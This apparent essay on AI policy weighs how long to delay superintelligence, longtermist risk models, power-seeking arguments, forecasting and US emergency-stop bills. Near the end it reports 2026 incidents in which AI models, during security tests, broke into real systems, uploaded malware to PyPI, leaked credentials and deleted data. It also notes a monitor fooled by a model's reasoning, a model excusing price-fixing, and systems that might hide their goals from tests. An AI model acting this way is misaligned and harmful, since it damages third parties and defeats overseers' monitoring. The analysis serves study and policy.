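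Congress could also make the conflict worse by trading one kind of protection for another. Saxena reports that Obernolte and Trahan's proposals would override state laws on how companies build AI models. The override would last three years unless Congress renewed it. Trahan's office said it would affect a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and parts of another on marking AI-generated content. States would keep their rules on how people use AI, along with general privacy and civil rights laws. Preventing a catastrophe doesn't require Congress to remove the other protections, so a legislator worried about both kinds of harm could support the safety rules and oppose the override.

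## How long to delay AI: living people against all possible people

People who want to slow AI down to protect living people and those who want to slow it down to protect all possible people may well support the same law today, but they are much less likely to agree on when it should end. About 170,000 people die every day, as Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, or roughly 62 million a year. If a safe superintelligence could cure most diseases and reverse ageing, each year of delay would let many of those people die while taking away almost none of humanity's future.

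### Safety before speed

On an impersonal view, delay causes a different loss, which Bostrom (2003) described in *Astronomical Waste*. Very advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy people across the reachable universe, and those people do not live while we wait for it. Newberry's figures for a settled Milky Way imply 10²⁵ lives per century, so a one-year delay loses 10²³ lives.

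This might seem to be an overwhelming case for haste, but Bostrom put safety before speed. If the future could last a billion years, a year's delay costs so small a share of its value that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of up to

0.01 × 10⁹ = 10⁷ years,

or ten million years.

On a person-affecting view, nothing is lost if the people who might have settled the Milky Way never exist. But a technology that arrives in 150 years, let alone ten million, comes too late for everyone alive now. Existing people gain from a delay only if it makes superintelligence safer before too many of them die.

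### The go/no-go model

Bostrom's 2026 paper considers only what would be best for people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to an operation for severe heart disease. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease will do so before long. He rejects the popular comparison to Russian roulette.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. If it is never launched, he assumes that the average person has 40 years left, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If it is launched, medicine might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, who has roughly a 0.07 per cent chance of dying each year. Someone who always faced that risk would live for about another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

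Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true as long as *x* is below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the break-even risk would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life also became twice as good.

### What the 97 per cent figure does not show

Bostrom told a reader in the comments on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the figure does not show that a 97 per cent risk of extinction is acceptable, because the model leaves out many important factors. The model compares launching now only with never launching, so the figure also does not show that launching now is better than waiting a year. Nor does it justify a company taking the risk on everyone else's behalf.

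The same reader pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom allows us to interpret the risk as the expected share of humanity that dies. On that interpretation, a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 97 per cent of people, provided the survivors live for 1,400 years. The second option would horrify most people, but anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's survival should prefer it to the first, because the survivors could have descendants.

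Bostrom replied that killing people at random may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that egalitarians would object to such unequal outcomes. Both points are reasonable, but they rely on moral considerations the model leaves out, so they are also reasons not to base a policy on its result.

The model also assumes that success brings very long lives to everyone. Suppose instead that only a tenth of people receive the new medicine, or that there is only a 10 per cent chance that it works. Life expectancy after a successful launch would then be

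0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years,

and the break-even risk would fall to 77 per cent. Another commenter imagined that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would benefit. In that case, the average gain would be so small that the break-even risk would be about one in 80,000. Even the 77 per cent figure hides a conflict, because the nine-tenths of people without access to the medicine would bear the full risk and gain nothing.

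Other readers worried about outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI systems. The model gives failure a value of zero, but if failure were as bad as a 1,400-year life is good, the break-even risk would be 49 per cent.

Bostrom conceded that he had picked the number 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily. He wanted to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk from AI is high, because he had seen opponents of AI claim or imply the opposite. He added that in his more realistic models, an immediate launch would not always be best, even if success brought lives of a billion years.

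### A rule for waiting

Those models include the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. The main trade-off can be stated as a rule, which simplifies Bostrom's first timing model and does not appear in his paper in this form.

Let *p* be the chance that launching now would end in catastrophe, and *h* the chance that a person dies of something else during a year of waiting. By waiting, the person risks missing a launch that would have succeeded, which costs *h* × (1 − *p*). The gain is the amount by which *p* falls during the year. Waiting therefore pays as long as

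yearly fall in AI risk > *h* × (1 − *p*).

Bostrom assumes that living people have a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. If the AI risk is 20 per cent, waiting is worthwhile for them only if that risk falls by more than two percentage points a year (0.025 × 0.8 = 0.02). His exact formula gives 1.93 points, because it also counts the year of life they have while waiting.

On an impersonal view, *h* is the chance that something other than AI destroys humanity's future during the year. Suppose this is 0.1 per cent, or nearly 10 per cent a century. The AI risk then needs to fall by only 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0008, or 0.08 percentage points a year. The other view uses the same estimate of the danger from AI but requires safety research to progress 25 times as fast.

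The next table starts from an AI risk of 20 per cent. The waits for living people come from the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the impersonal waits come from applying the rule until waiting is no longer worthwhile. The rates of progress are relative, so a 10 per cent fall takes the risk from 20 to 18 per cent in the first year.

| How much the AI risk falls each year | Best wait for living people | Best wait on the impersonal view |
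|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | None |
| 1% | None | 79 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 29 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 7 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 2.7 years |

The two views conflict most when safety research makes slow but steady progress. If there is almost no progress, neither view supports waiting, and if progress is very fast, both support a delay of no more than a few years. On Bostrom's assumptions, a government would therefore struggle to justify the length of a 30-year moratorium to people who count only the living.

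Even on the impersonal view, AI need not be perfectly safe before launch. In the row where the risk falls by 1 per cent a year, the best time to launch is after 79 years, with a 9 per cent chance of catastrophe, because by then the other dangers to humanity during a longer wait would outweigh the safety gained from more research. If those other dangers amounted to 1 per cent a year instead of 0.1, the 29-year wait in the next row would shrink to about eight years. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, was surprised at how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent.

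Binder also warned that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept larger gambles, so spreading safety techniques might not always make humanity safer. For example, a selfish developer might hold back a system with a 98 per cent chance of killing everyone, but launch it once better techniques had cut that chance to 50 per cent.

The figure of 2.5 per cent overstates how impatient living people should be. It gives the right average lifespan, but most deaths come in old age, so far fewer than 2.5 per cent of people will die next year. Bostrom's daily figure implies 62 million deaths a year, which is only about 0.8 per cent of the world's population. At that rate, a 20 per cent AI risk would have to fall by only about 0.6 percentage points a year to make waiting worthwhile. If the risk fell by 10 per cent a year, the best wait for living people would rise from eight months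 to roughly ten years. That is still much less than 29 years, but it is long enough to support a substantial moratorium without considering future generations.

### Discounting and the value of extra years

In his next models, Bostrom changes how much people value the centuries they might gain. He first discounts later years by 3 per cent a year, simply because they are later. This alone cuts the break-even risk in the go/no-go model from 97 to about 44 per cent.

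He then supposes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now. This favours an earlier launch, since people would spend less time in today's worse conditions.

Finally, Bostrom allows for the likelihood that extra years become less valuable the more of them a person already has. Few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. He uses a typical estimate from health economics, in which doubling the years multiplies their value by only about 1.7. The table shows how the best wait changes with each step.

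| Version of the model | 20% risk, falling by 10% a year | 50% risk, falling by 10% a year | 80% risk, falling by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14.3 years |
| Later years discounted at 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 75.8 years |
| The same, with life twice as good after launch | None | 6.7 years | 27.1 years |
| The same, with extra years worth less and less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 31.7 years |

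Bostrom emphasises that most of the delays are modest, and that long ones are best only when the danger is very high and safety improves slowly. But the risks that remain at launch are substantial. In the last version of the model, if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, it is best to launch when the chance of killing everyone is still about 20 per cent. If the risk falls by 50 per cent a year, about 4 per cent remains at the best launch time.

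People who think the present danger is high can also use the model to argue for a long pause. Yudkowsky and Soares regard extinction as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence soon. If the risk starts at 95 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, the last version gives a wait of 46 years, even though it leaves out anyone born in the meantime.

### A short pause at the end

Bostrom thinks the timing of a pause matters as much as its length. Before anyone can build superintelligence, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which safety methods will still work. Once they have the superintelligent system, they can test it in a controlled environment and use its abilities to speed up their work. He expects safety to improve very quickly for the first few months, fairly quickly for about another year, and then more and more slowly.

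In one of his scenarios, developers are five years from being able to launch superintelligence, and the risk from launching it falls by 10 per cent a year until then. After that it falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for just under four months, 25 per cent for a year, 10 per cent for five years and 2 per cent from then on. The best pause once the system is ready is just under four months if launching today would carry a 20 per cent risk, 1.3 years if the risk today is 50 per cent, and three years if it is 80 per cent.

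If developers could also reach that point sooner, living people facing a 20 per cent risk should want them to get there as soon as possible and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The pauses so often last just under four months or 1.3 years because Bostrom assumes that progress slows down at those points. Nobody has measured how quickly safety research would advance with a finished superintelligence, so the figures mostly reflect his guess. He is more convincing on the qualitative point that a year spent studying the real system may well be worth more than a year spent studying its predecessors.

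Tests would help developers decide when to end the pause. Bostrom imagines a crude test that a system with a 20 per cent risk of causing catastrophe would fail a fifth of the time. In the five-year scenario, if developers begin with no idea how dangerous the system is, such tests double the average pause from 1.5 to three years and lower the average risk at launch from 15 to 11.5 per cent. In another scenario, they shorten the average pause from more than six years to about four, because developers can launch early when the results are good. This is an argument for a licence that depends on test results, although Bostrom thinks it would be difficult to write the criteria precisely enough.

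Late testing could also create false confidence. In *Full speed ahead!*, a critique of Bostrom and of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence might understand its situation well enough to hide its goals or its abilities. The most dangerous systems would then be the most likely to pass the tests, and a rule that let developers race ahead and pause only at the end would base the most important decision on test results when they are least reliable.

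A late pause also requires developers to stop just when their product is most valuable. Bostrom prefers that the leading company use its lead for extra safety work, because this requires no regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he acknowledges that no company is clearly ahead and that any lead amounts to a few months. A pause of 1.3 years would therefore probably require the state to step in.

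Bostrom lists many ways a government's pause could go wrong. A national moratorium that exempted the military could shift AI development to less accountable institutions and make a coup easier. If chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, AI could advance explosively when the pause ended. An early pause that seemed pointless could make people less willing to accept a later one. A pause could also become permanent without anyone choosing it. The people with power over it might be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and so might their successors.

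A commenter objected that most of these are examples of failed pauses, and that a successful one would also stop work on chips and algorithms and continue until there was broad agreement that AI was safe. Lawmakers can design a pause to avoid some of these problems. But a pause that covered algorithms would restrict ordinary research far more severely, and one that lasted until there was broad agreement might never end. Bostrom sees some promise in a more limited deal, under which the United States and China would suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres were idle.

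### The old and the young

Living people have conflicting interests, which an average for all of them hides. Suppose that AI carries a 20 per cent risk. Someone with a 10 per cent chance of dying in the next year should want to wait only if the risk is falling by more than eight points a year. For a healthy 20-year-old, whose chance of dying is about 0.07 per cent, a fall of only 0.056 points is enough, which is less than the 0.08 points needed on the impersonal view. For the time being, a young person who cares only about staying alive has reason to be at least as patient as a longtermist.

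Bostrom accepts that the old and the sick have more to gain from an early launch than the young and healthy. So do the poor, because they have less to lose and can generally expect to die sooner, even though poor countries have younger populations. He adds that many policy analysts give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, which would make the best launch date for living people as a whole earlier.

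Waiting would be much more attractive if years beyond 70 added little value, because success would matter less and the interests of the young would count for more. Someone might hold this view because a person who has reached 70 has already had a full life, while a child killed by AI has not. Bostrom thinks people find it plausible mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

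### Children, parents and the survival of humanity

People also care about others, so an old woman may prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake. Bostrom replies that her grandchildren may want an earlier one for her sake, so concern for relatives might roughly cancel out.

That reply does not cover concern for people who have not been born. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in the forum discussion that besides a long and pleasant life, ordinary people want the world not to end and want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people have these preferences. He thought AI might help people understand the world, but said that the wish for humanity to survive belonged in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he had set aside for possible future work.

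Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, compared the paper's moral outlook to that of a sociopath who will let any number of others die to avoid dying himself. He argued that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that philosophers commonly work out the implications of views they do not fully accept. He regards concern for existing people as only one part of a sound moral view.

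They also disagreed about what voters want. Bostrom pointed out that governments spend far less on preventing climate change and managing nuclear waste than on their present citizens, and often leave debts to later generations. Habryka replied that almost any politician would still consider it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive lived happily until they died. Habryka seems right, because people can care much less about future generations than about themselves without being indifferent to human extinction.

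Even a little concern for future generations makes the best delay much longer. One reader reran Bostrom's first timing model, assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With an initial risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait rises from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, while the risk at launch falls from about 19 to 6 per cent. In every case the reader checked, the best launch date was at least four years later than before.

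This result reduces the practical gap between the moral views. Most people give possible people some weight, but less than they give the living. Even a modest weight is enough to support a pause of about a decade, though not a delay of many centuries for a tiny reduction in risk.

### Häggström's criticism

Häggström considers Bostrom's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause". If critics object to a reckless conclusion, Bostrom can say he was only working out what follows from one moral view. Häggström thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for choosing to publish this analysis and to postpone the impersonal one, which may come too late to matter.

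Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, but he states some of his conclusions without that qualification. He calls surgery the appropriate comparison for superintelligence, although a failed operation kills only the patient, who agreed to it. In one version of the paper, he calls it "clear" that people alive today will live longer if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, while in the forum version he calls this only "plausible".

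Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (February 2026) reproduced Bostrom's abstract, which mentions a "person-affecting stance". Readers who don't know the term could easily miss that Bostrom gives future generations no weight.

Häggström also doubts that people would accept the risks in Bostrom's tables. He expects that the average person would refuse even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000, and would think the question absurd. Häggström is guessing about public opinion, but Bostrom's figures are not evidence of consent either, since he calculates what would be good for people without asking them.

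Häggström thinks the most serious omission is consent. He thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but that developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. Kulveit had made a similar point about the surgery comparison, in which a planner seems to decide when to operate without consulting the patient. Bostrom replied that a patient can make the final decision and still benefit from an analysis of the risks. He added that the process that determines when superintelligence arrives will probably not be fully legitimate.

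The demand for consent is a strong objection to a company launching a dangerous system on its own authority. But a long moratorium also burdens people who may not agree to it. At current death rates, about 1.8 billion people would die during the 29-year wait that the impersonal view can support. Nobody knows how many of them a safe superintelligence would have saved, or whether one built sooner would have been safe. A government that chose such a delay for the sake of possible people would still owe the living a justification.

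## How much evidence of danger coercion requires

A government that delays AI also owes people evidence that AI endangers them or their descendants, and that the restriction would reduce the danger. Both claims are largely predictions, and people who share the same values disagree about them. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI into separate premises. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about what will happen and what causes what, and rarely about present facts. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast it will advance and whether we could recover from a failure.

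### Thorstad's model

The estimate that a one-in-a-million reduction in risk saves 100 million lives depends on the assumption that humanity will last about a million years if it survives the present danger. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, tests that assumption in *High risk, low reward* (2023). His argument is compatible with expected value and the total view, so longtermists cannot dismiss it by defending their ethics.

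The simplest version of the model assumes that every century humanity survives has the same value, *v*, that the risk of extinction, *r*, is the same in every century, and that nothing of value follows extinction. The expected value of the future is then

*v* × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*.

At a risk of 20 per cent a century, this comes to 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or four centuries. At 0.1 per cent, it is 999 centuries.

Suppose that a restriction on AI cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent. If humanity survives this century, it gets the value of this century and, on average, of four more. The restriction is therefore worth

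0.02 × 5*v* = 0.1*v*,

or a tenth of one century's value. If the risk were 2 per cent and the restriction cut it to 1.8, the answer would be the same. A greater danger gives the restriction more risk to remove, but it also shortens the future that the restriction protects.

A fixed reduction in extinction risk is worth less when the risk in every century is higher. If each century has ten billion lives and a 20 per cent risk of extinction, the one-in-a-million reduction saves 50,000 expected lives, only about six times the 8,000 it would save among people alive now.

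Thorstad tries several ways to restore the larger figure. If a century's value grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, cutting this century's 20 per cent risk by a tenth is worth half the present century's value. If it grows with the square of that number, the cut is worth 4.5 times the present century's value. If value does not grow, even a restriction that lowered the risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of the present century's value.

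The same cut is worth far more if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.01 per cent in every later one, so that we can expect about 10,000 more centuries if we survive this one. The cut is then worth 0.02 × 10,000*v*, or the value of about 200 centuries. The next table shows how quickly the benefit shrinks if the dangerous period lasts longer or the later risk is higher. The first row applies Thorstad's formula to a single dangerous century, and the others come from the paper.

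| Centuries at 20 per cent risk | Later risk of 1 per cent | Later risk of 0.1 per cent | Later risk of 0.01 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 20 | 200 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares this to a person's own survival. Someone who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of one weekend, but can expect a long life if they survive, should do a great deal to get through it. Someone who faces that risk every day for a year will almost certainly die anyway, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

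Longtermists who think the present risk is high therefore need the time of perils hypothesis. Thorstad considers three common explanations of why the danger would pass and finds them inadequate. The first is that humanity will become wiser. If that means, for example, that nations start to act as one, a country with 5 per cent of the world's people would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction, far too little to produce the required fall in risk. The second is that richer societies will spend more on safety. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model they do, but the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most people who worry about AI think it comes from new technology. The third is that we will settle other planets. This would protect us from asteroids, but hardly from a superintelligence that could follow the settlers.

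A fourth explanation, which Thorstad mentions but sets aside, is that AI itself could end the dangerous period, perhaps by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. If only advanced AI can make humanity safe, a permanent ban on it would keep us in danger. But an entity powerful enough to prevent every catastrophe might also be able to impose a permanent tyranny.

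The best reply to Thorstad is that longtermists need not be sure that the danger is temporary. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the future looks like the top right cell of the table, and otherwise the risk stays at 20 per cent, the cut is worth

0.01 × 200 + 0.99 × 0.1 ≈ 2.1 centuries.

That is about 21 billion lives. Even a tenth of a century is worth a billion lives, so on the most pessimistic version of the model, a restriction that lowered the risk from 20 to 18 per cent would justify considerable sacrifices. Thorstad's argument counts most strongly against accepting heavy coercion for minute reductions in risk. To defend such coercion, a longtermist has to give significant weight to a safe and very long future. Doing so may mean relying on small probabilities, and it brings back the problem of fanaticism.

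### How long our influence lasts

The philosopher Christian Tarsney examined a related difficulty in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. If we put the world into a better state today, later events may undo our work, or might have brought about the same state without us. Our influence lasts 1,000 years on average if the chance of such an event is 0.1 per cent a year, and a million years if the chance is one in a million.

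Tarsney concluded that the case for longtermism looks robust if we simply maximise expected value and do not mind relying on minuscule probabilities of enormous benefits, but that on some common views about how the world works, the case depends heavily on those probabilities. Much of the potential benefit comes from a scenario in which humanity spreads through space in every direction, occupying a volume that grows with the cube of time. *High risk, low reward* cautions that such growth would require a civilisation to stay aggressively focused on expansion for many centuries.

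The obvious threats to a law on AI are repeal and evasion. If a ban has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it will last ten years on average. It could still affect the next million years if those ten years gave researchers time to solve a problem that would otherwise have killed everyone. But if developers then built the same system and made the same mistake, the ban would only have postponed the catastrophe.

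### Whether capable AI would seek power

Much of the concern about extinction rests on the prediction that capable AI systems will try to take control. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a careful version of the argument, which claims that by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, meaning systems that make and carry out plans.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
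3. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad argues that the usual support for the third and fourth steps is too weak. Defenders note that power is useful for almost any goal, and infer that agents with very different goals will pursue it. Thorstad replies that money is useful for most human goals too, yet most of us would not rob a bank even if we could get away with it, because we also care about other people and the law. Carlsmith's conclusion requires agents that would accept the permanent loss of all human power to get what they want.

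Experiments have produced agents with badly chosen goals. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomato plants, put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Another learned to open chests with keys, but in new surroundings it collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad objects that these systems were very simple, and that modern language models understand much more about what people want. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine itself as a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, it refused to give every human a tumour to speed up the research.

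Other researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents will seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues showed in 2021 that, for most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, an agent does better by keeping its options open. In a simplified example, an agent can shut down, or keep running and then choose among three other outcomes. If we assign four different rewards to the four outcomes at random, shutting down gets the highest reward only a quarter of the time, so the agent usually does better by staying on.

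Thorstad makes three objections. First, avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. Second, the theorem depends on how we count outcomes. If we replaced the shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states in which the agent counted sheep, the theorem would imply that most agents would choose to count sheep forever. Third, developers do not assign rewards at random. Similarly, there are many more ways to harm an old woman crossing the road than to help her, but it is not by luck that a decent person wants to help.

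The last two objections to the theorem are convincing. The exchange with GPT-4o is much weaker evidence, because a model can say what is right and then do something else. Anthropic found that its model Claude Fable 5 made excuses for fixing prices in a business test after calling the practice unethical.

Thorstad concludes that policymakers' unprecedented interest in existential risk from AI needs a correspondingly strong argument. A gap in that argument would not be evidence that AI is safe, however, and how much it matters depends on whether the state must show that a model is dangerous or the developer must show that it is safe.

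### Whether forecasts can justify a law

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put the burden of justification on the state, arguing that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that acts on a forecaster's probability must be able to justify it to the public, even though the forecaster need not explain it.

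They see three ways to support an estimate of the risk that AI causes human extinction: past cases, theory and personal judgment. Insurers use past cases, but AI has never caused an extinction, and no other event is similar enough to base an estimate on. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining records of small impacts with physics, but they have no comparable theory of technological progress and how people will govern it. That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In a 2022 tournament where participants spent months trying to persuade one another, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median expert forecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the forecasters gave figures very close to zero.

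Narayanan and Kapoor show that we can't judge someone's forecasts of rare events by how well they have predicted other events. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability, and another who is equally good but never gives a figure below 1 per cent. Under one standard scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show that the first is better. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate the risk of extinction a thousandfold, and nobody could tell from their record.

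In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman of the forecasting platform Metaculus replies that assigning probabilities to such events can still be useful for policy. The reply has force because a government cannot avoid taking a position, and its judgment is harder to check if it refuses to write down a number. For example, a legislator who rejects a $1 billion-a-year testing rule as too expensive is implicitly judging that it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by less than about one in 90,000 over a decade.

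Still, officials can treat a probability estimate as a rough guess. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) notes that there is little empirical evidence about catastrophic risk from AI and recommends ways to handle the uncertainty without relying on probabilities alone. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would do good across a wide range of risk estimates, even if the risk is negligible. A reader of their essay sensibly added that the policies should also do good if the risk is high.

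Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, but they leave the argument for a later essay. Their claim is plausible, because restrictions could give the lead to a more reckless developer or move the work into secret military projects. However, the same reader pointed out that uncertainty about the risk also affects this claim. If nobody can estimate the risk from AI well enough to justify a restriction, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that the restriction would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor can reasonably say that those who want to restrict freedom have to prove their case, but this supports only the weaker claim that we don't know whether the restriction would help.

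Another reader argued that it is difficult to measure how much a law would add to AI safety. With asteroids, we can compare the risk if we do nothing with the risk if we build a defence. But AI companies already work on making their systems controllable because customers want products that do as they are told, so it isn't obvious what would happen without safety work.

### What the incidents of 2026 show

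By late 2026, the discussion could draw on real incidents as well as thought experiments and toy systems. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told to retrieve secret information from a fictional target and that they had no internet access, but they did have access because an outside company had misconfigured the tests.

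In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malware to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most software written in Python. Fifteen systems installed the malware, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. It wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. When Anthropic's researchers later replayed the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

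Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because the names were similar. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model stopped when it recognised its target was real, but in most of the researchers' reruns it continued the attack.

Anthropic attributes these actions to biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to evade oversight. It searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases and found no others as serious. Anthropic was investigating its own products, but it has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluation group, investigate too.

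Other cases make it harder to blame these incidents on one faulty test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access. Broadband Breakfast reported that an agent built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal evaluation.

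These incidents are strong evidence of a present danger. Capable models can do real damage that nobody intended, and developers may not foresee it. Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. One type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning persuaded it that the environment was simulated. In a recreation of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent.

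The incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction. The testers had asked the models to hack something and had removed the safeguards used in the public versions. Each model was still trying to complete its exercise, which fits Thorstad's view that an agent can pursue a goal harmfully without seeking power over humanity. The incidents also don't directly support the warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI agents acting together might seize the whole internet in as little as six months, as CNA reported. Each of Anthropic's incidents involved a single copy of a model working alone.

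Invented figures can illustrate the difference. Suppose that incidents like these had a 90 per cent chance of happening if AI is heading for a catastrophe, and a 60 per cent chance if it is merely unreliable. Seeing them should then raise our estimate of the odds of catastrophe by half. Someone who began with a 10 per cent estimate should move to about 14 per cent, and someone who began with 0.1 per cent to 0.15 per cent. Both should worry more, but their estimates will still differ by a factor of almost 100.

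The absence of deaths is not a good reason for comfort either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal observes that a forecast based on the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe today's technology, not the future systems people fear.

The incidents are better evidence of which restrictions work. Anthropic believes none of its four cases would have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet. It also found that the safeguards on one of its public models would have blocked the three cases it studied in depth. A legislator could therefore require developers to isolate dangerous tests without settling disputes about superintelligence. There is no comparable evidence that a long ban on large training runs would prevent extinction.

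### Two standards of proof before Congress

Two rival proposals before the US Congress in late 2026 would let the federal government stop a dangerous model. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge first. The Secretary of Commerce could act alone under the FRONTIER Act after making a written finding, according to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), a summary from the office of Representative Lori Trahan.

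| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | The Secretary of Commerce |
| What they must find | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Where the danger must come from | A biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control | Any source that meets the act's definition of catastrophic risk |
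| Action on early evidence | Evaluators must report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but only a judge can suspend the model | The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination |

Both texts require the danger to be imminent. They differ most clearly in who has to be convinced, and when. A judge is more likely than an official to test the evidence, but a hearing takes time. PolicyRisk reports that provisional orders under the FRONTIER Act could lapse after about 45 days, while final orders would generally last up to 90 days and could be renewed. The Attorney General could go to court to enforce them.

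Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considers Anthropic's version weaker. But someone who takes safety seriously might still prefer weaker emergency powers if they don't trust the president to use them responsibly, he adds in comments quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. The concern is real, because officials can already interrupt access to a model without first convincing a judge that a catastrophe is imminent. US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026, The News International reported. Anthropic's draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model on its own authority.

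The word "imminent" may be too demanding in either text. It suits a bomb about to explode better than a model that could become dangerous once someone steals its weights, since no order could then recall them. Anthropic used looser language in its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which defines a catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material". In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the aim was to let a court block a model that has dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. An evaluator can test for both today, whereas establishing imminence requires predicting what someone will do with the model.

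The 2026 incidents probably would not have met either standard, since they caused nothing close to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They also expose a gap in the AI Kill Switch Act, which, as Broadband Breakfast points out, covers only incidents outside structured testing and only systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face breach, which came to light two days before the bill was introduced, began inside a test of an unreleased model. The act leaves out accidents in testing, even though they are some of the best evidence of danger we have.

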